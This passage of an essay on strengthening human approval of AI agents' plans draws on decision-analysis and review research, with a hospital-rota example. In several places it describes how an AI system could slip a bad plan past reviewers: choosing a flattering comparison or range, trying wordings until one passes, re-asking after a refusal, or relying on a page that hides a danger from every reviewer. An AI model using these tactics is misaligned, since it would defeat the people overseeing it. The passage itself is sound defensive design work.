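2. An analyst gives each of these attributes a scale from 0 to 100 that covers every reasonably possible result, and keeps that range fixed. People then say how much the full range of one attribute matters compared with the full range of another.
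3. The analyst multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.
4. The analyst changes the weights and scores to see whether the answer changes.

This example for a hospital rota uses invented figures. The manager says that improving evening waits from worst to best matters twice as much as the same improvement at night, and that night waits matter four times as much as cost. Higher scores are better.

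| | Weight | New rota | Present rota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening waits | 8 | 90 | 40 |
| Night waits | 4 | 20 | 70 |
| Cost | 1 | 50 | 60 |
| Weighted average | | 65 | 51 |

The two statements imply that evening waits matter eight times as much as cost. The analyst asks the manager to compare the two directly, and if the manager says "three times", at least one of the answers needs to be reconsidered. The fourth step shows how much an error in these answers matters. With the other figures fixed, the new rota is the better option as long as evening waits matter more than 1.05 times as much as night waits. If the manager is sure of "twice", the estimate could be well off without changing the result, but the result isn't settled if the manager might say "about the same" on another day.

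Adding up scores makes sense only if the value of one attribute does not depend on the level of another. Gregory and colleagues also expect that some people will find it repugnant to put numbers on such things, and that different groups will reach different totals.

Robin Gregory later used the approach on real decisions, described in the Environmental Law Institute's *Economic Research and Policy Concerning Water Use and Watershed Management* (1999). On the Alouette River in British Columbia, about 20 representatives had to recommend how much water a power company should release from a dam. Some options needed no detailed analysis. Occasional surges of water to help salmon were clearly worthwhile, and removing the dam would have endangered people living nearby. The group focused its analysis on flows between 70 and 100 cubic feet per second, where it weighed lost electricity against extra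 fish. Gregory recommends this extra precision for close or irreversible decisions. He also concedes that nobody has good criteria for when a constructed value is "well-formed". The method can show that a manager's answers are consistent with each other, but not that they are right.

### Something to compare the plan with

Comparison is meant to help reviewers judge attributes that they cannot judge in isolation. One of the better tests is a hiring experiment, *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012), in which 554 students acted as employers. Other students, the "employees", had completed two rounds of adding up numbers or finding words in a grid. An employer saw an employee's gender and first-round score, then either hired that person or took someone at random from a pool that had averaged 10 correct answers. Employers earned $1 for each answer their employee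 had got right in the second round. First-round scores predicted second-round scores, but gender did not.

Some employers saw one candidate. Others saw a man and a woman together, one with a score of 10 and the other with 9. These were the results for arithmetic, which people tend to associate with men:

| Candidate | Hired when seen alone | Hired when seen with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |
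| Man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |

Across both tasks, about 51% of employers chose the weaker candidate in separate evaluation and 8% did so in joint evaluation. Employers who saw two candidates had three options instead of two, but with random choices this would have lowered the share choosing the weaker candidate only from 50% to 33%.

Bohnet and colleagues chose close calls, where they expected stereotypes to matter most. Their explanation is that comparison increases the influence of past scores and reduces the influence of stereotypes, but when their analysis allowed for both effects at once, only the first remained statistically significant.

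Employers who saw only one candidate still knew the pool's average and could go back to the pool. A manager is in a similar position if the approval form ends with "or keep the present rota". The experiment suggests that this brief mention may not be enough of a comparison, and that the form should show the present rota as a full second plan, with the same figures in the same order. Always using the present rota as the alternative would also stop an AI system from choosing a weak one to make its own plan look good.

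When people choose between options such as two plans, they give the most important attribute more weight than when they adjust one option until it equals the other. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* examines this pattern, called the prominence effect. For example, a manager might choose the slightly safer of two hospital rotas even though it costs much more, but when asked how much extra the hospital should pay for that added safety, name a sum far below the difference in cost.

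A reference range can help when no good alternative exists, as it did with Hsee's CD players, but its width affects how large a difference looks. Gregory and colleagues fix the range in advance and make it cover all reasonable results. If someone other than the AI system set the range this way, the system would be unable to pick a flattering range for each plan.

Carlson and Bond (2006) suggest showing people the possible levels of each attribute before they see any options. Someone who reads that the bottom of a backpack may be leather, nylon or rubber tends to think "I like nylon" straight away, and this early reaction should make the later choice depend less on which backpacks are on offer. The manager could likewise read a list of possible night staffing levels before opening the plan.

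### Both wordings, and criteria set in advance

An approval form can counter framing effects by always giving both halves of a figure, such as "92% of patients were seen within four hours and 8% were not." This doesn't reliably correct the reader's judgment, because DeKay still found a framing effect when every description was complete. It does more to restrict the writer, since a system that can try several wordings may find one that gets a bad plan approved, while a fixed template allows only one. However, readers lose whatever an honest writer's choice of words would have conveyed, and those who notice that the two halves suggest different judgments may end up with no clear view.

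Reviewers can also write down their criteria before they see the plan. Simon and colleagues found that students' ratings shifted as they chose between jobs, and writing criteria down first is meant to limit this kind of shift. The wording stays fixed, though reviewers can still reinterpret it.

How people state their criteria affects the quality of their decisions. *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids*, a review of software that helps patients choose treatments, found that trade-off exercises, such as ranking outcomes from most to least important, improved decisions. Rating each outcome separately can fail because a patient may rate them all as equally important. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of about 800 patients, living as long as possible and suffering as little as possible both had a median importance of 10 out of 10. Those ratings would not help a doctor decide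 whether to recommend a treatment that prolongs life but increases suffering. *Clarifying Values* lists a method that gives people a fixed number of points to divide among the attributes, so they can give more to one only by giving less to another.

Criteria also have to help decide whether a plan is acceptable. Most of the permission rules that Yan's participants wrote did not, because they only required the assistant to ask. An approver could use "Keep at least six nurses on at night" to decide a case that "patient safety matters" would leave open.

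The main risk of using a list of criteria is that the list will be too short. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research showing that organisations make better decisions when they use a wider set of criteria, and that firms often use too few. A manager who only ticks off five criteria may miss a problem outside the list that they would have noticed in an ordinary reading. Asking the people affected to help write the list, as Gregory and colleagues do, reduces this risk but takes time.

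### Arguing against the plan, and asking again

Readers can easily find reasons to approve an orderly plan. Psychologists have long tried to curb overconfidence by telling people to "consider the opposite", and an approval form could do the same by requiring the best reason to refuse. Specific prompts are likely to work better than a general one, since Redelmeier and colleagues found that medical students were more likely to recommend a brain scan when serious diagnoses were named. For a plan that moves ward staff, the form might therefore include a question about who would be worse off at night, or which other wards rely on those staff.

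The same study shows that naming a danger makes it seem more likely, whether or not it is, so this remedy will produce some false rejections. A written objection is also weak evidence that the reviewer thought carefully. People in the choice-blindness experiments gave fluent reasons for choosing faces they had actually rejected, and a practised reviewer could write a stock objection to any plan before approving it.

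Asking a reviewer the same question twice can reveal unstable verdicts. This adds little work for clear cases, because people seldom contradict themselves on those, as Boerstler and colleagues found in their kidney study. If the two answers conflict, the plan therefore needs more discussion. But a reviewer who remembers the first answer may just repeat it.

Changing the form of the question makes it harder for reviewers to simply repeat an earlier answer. A reviewer might favour one plan when choosing and another when naming a price, as people did with cleaner air and consumer goods in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values* (Irwin, Slovic and colleagues, 1993). The reviewer would then know that the preference depended on the form of the question. Training may help people reconcile the answers. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision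 Analytic Preference Judgments* applied Payne and colleagues' code by teaching people the method and letting them practise on a familiar decision before the real one. The resulting weights seemed free of the prominence effect, but the only participants were two managers of oyster habitats.

Another approach is to change one figure and ask again. Gregory and a colleague did this in Tillamook Bay, Oregon, where residents were considering fences to keep cattle out of streams. Of 28 people, 15 preferred to fence off a 50-foot strip on each bank and 13 preferred a 15-foot strip. Cutting the cost of the wider strip from $6 million to $4.5 million changed nobody's choice, but cutting the farmland lost from 3,000 acres to 300 led a substantial number to switch to it. The residents' first answers had not revealed that their choices depended much more on land than on money.

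However, a system can abuse the chance to ask for approval twice. Suppose that a bad plan has a 30% chance of passing each time, independently. If it needs two approvals, it passes 9% of the time. If the system can ask again after a refusal and needs only one approval, the plan passes 51% of the time. Requiring two approvals also blocks more good plans, since a plan with a 90% chance of passing once has an 81% chance of passing twice.

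### Three reviewers with one screen

Adding people looks like a simpler way to get the same protection. Suppose that each reviewer approves 24.2% of unsafe requests and 85.8% of legitimate ones, as volunteers did with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and that a request needs all three reviewers to agree. If their errors are independent, the shares that pass are

unsafe: 0.242³ ≈ 1.4%

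legitimate: 0.858³ ≈ 63%.

Suppose 10 in every 1,000 requests are unsafe. Using three reviewers instead of one reduces the number of unsafe requests let through from 2.4 to 0.14 on average, but raises the number of legitimate requests refused from about 141 to 365. That is roughly 98 more legitimate requests refused for each additional unsafe request stopped.

A majority vote, which requires only two approvals out of three, passes 14.7% of unsafe requests and 94.5% of legitimate ones, so both kinds of error are rarer than with a single reviewer.

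All these figures depend on the assumption that reviewers make mistakes independently. That is plausible for lapses of attention, since one person may be tired while another is alert, but not for mistakes caused by a page that all three read. If the page omits the link between a harmless-looking file and confidential records, all three will probably approve the request for the same reason.

To see how quickly this removes the benefit, suppose the page completely hides the danger in a share h of unsafe requests, so every reviewer approves them. Reviewers approve the rest independently, at whatever rate keeps each reviewer's overall approval rate for unsafe requests at 24.2%.

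| Unsafe requests with a hidden danger (h) | Approved by one reviewer | Approved by all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.2% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 24.2% | 10.4% |
| 20% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| 24.2% | 24.2% | 24.2% |

Adding reviewers cannot bring the last column below h. An organisation that measured only each reviewer's error rate could not tell which row applies to it. To find out, it would have to plant unsafe requests and count how many got past every reviewer.

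The remedy is to give the reviewers different information. One could see the plan beside the present rota, another could read the agent's raw log, and a third could see a summary from a separate system. The reviewers should also have different backgrounds. Gregory and colleagues recommend consulting three to ten groups of people with different interests, because an environmental organisation and a chamber of commerce will list different things that matter about a lake. A night nurse might add more to the hospital's panel than two further managers. The reviewers should also give their verdicts before they talk to one another, because otherwise they may all adopt the first opinion they hear.

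### When to ask

Agent designs let a person intervene at different moments. A plan preview comes before the agent acts, step confirmation before a particular action, and a pause stops work already under way. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, also discusses rollback, which undoes what an agent has done.

Slow remedies are well suited to the preview because nothing has happened yet, so the reviewer has time to set criteria, compare the plan with the present arrangement and argue against it. Few organisations could do this for every plan. Following Gregory's advice, they could reserve it for plans that are close calls or hard to reverse.

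Reviewers have only a few seconds to confirm each step, and those who answer dozens of requests soon stop reading them. If they had to give a reason against each one, they would probably learn to type "none". It would be better for software to compare each action with the criteria and the approved plan from the preview, and to ask only about departures, showing what changed and what it would cause. This would also catch a substituted item that a reviewer relying on memory might miss. The software should choose which departures to ask about by their consequences rather than by the size of the action because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a single click can confirm a destructive operation.

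A pause is a good time to repeat the question, because the facts may have changed since the preview. Windows and files change while an agent works, and some information appears only after a tool has run. An approval should therefore lapse if the figures it was based on move beyond a set limit. A pause can also provide evidence of what the plan does, which a preview cannot. The hospital could try the rota on one ward for two weeks, then stop and compare the actual night waits with the predicted ones before going further. Rollback makes such trials less risky, but it cannot undo the effects of a message that someone has already read or a night that a patient has spent waiting.

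### What nobody listed

Even the full method of Gregory and colleagues relies on experts to predict what will happen. If nobody tells the analyst that the night nurses also check drugs for the other ward, the total will not account for late drugs. Changing the weights will not reveal the gap, because the analyst can reweight only the attributes already listed. Comparing the plan with the present rota will not reveal it either if the description of that rota omits the same duty.
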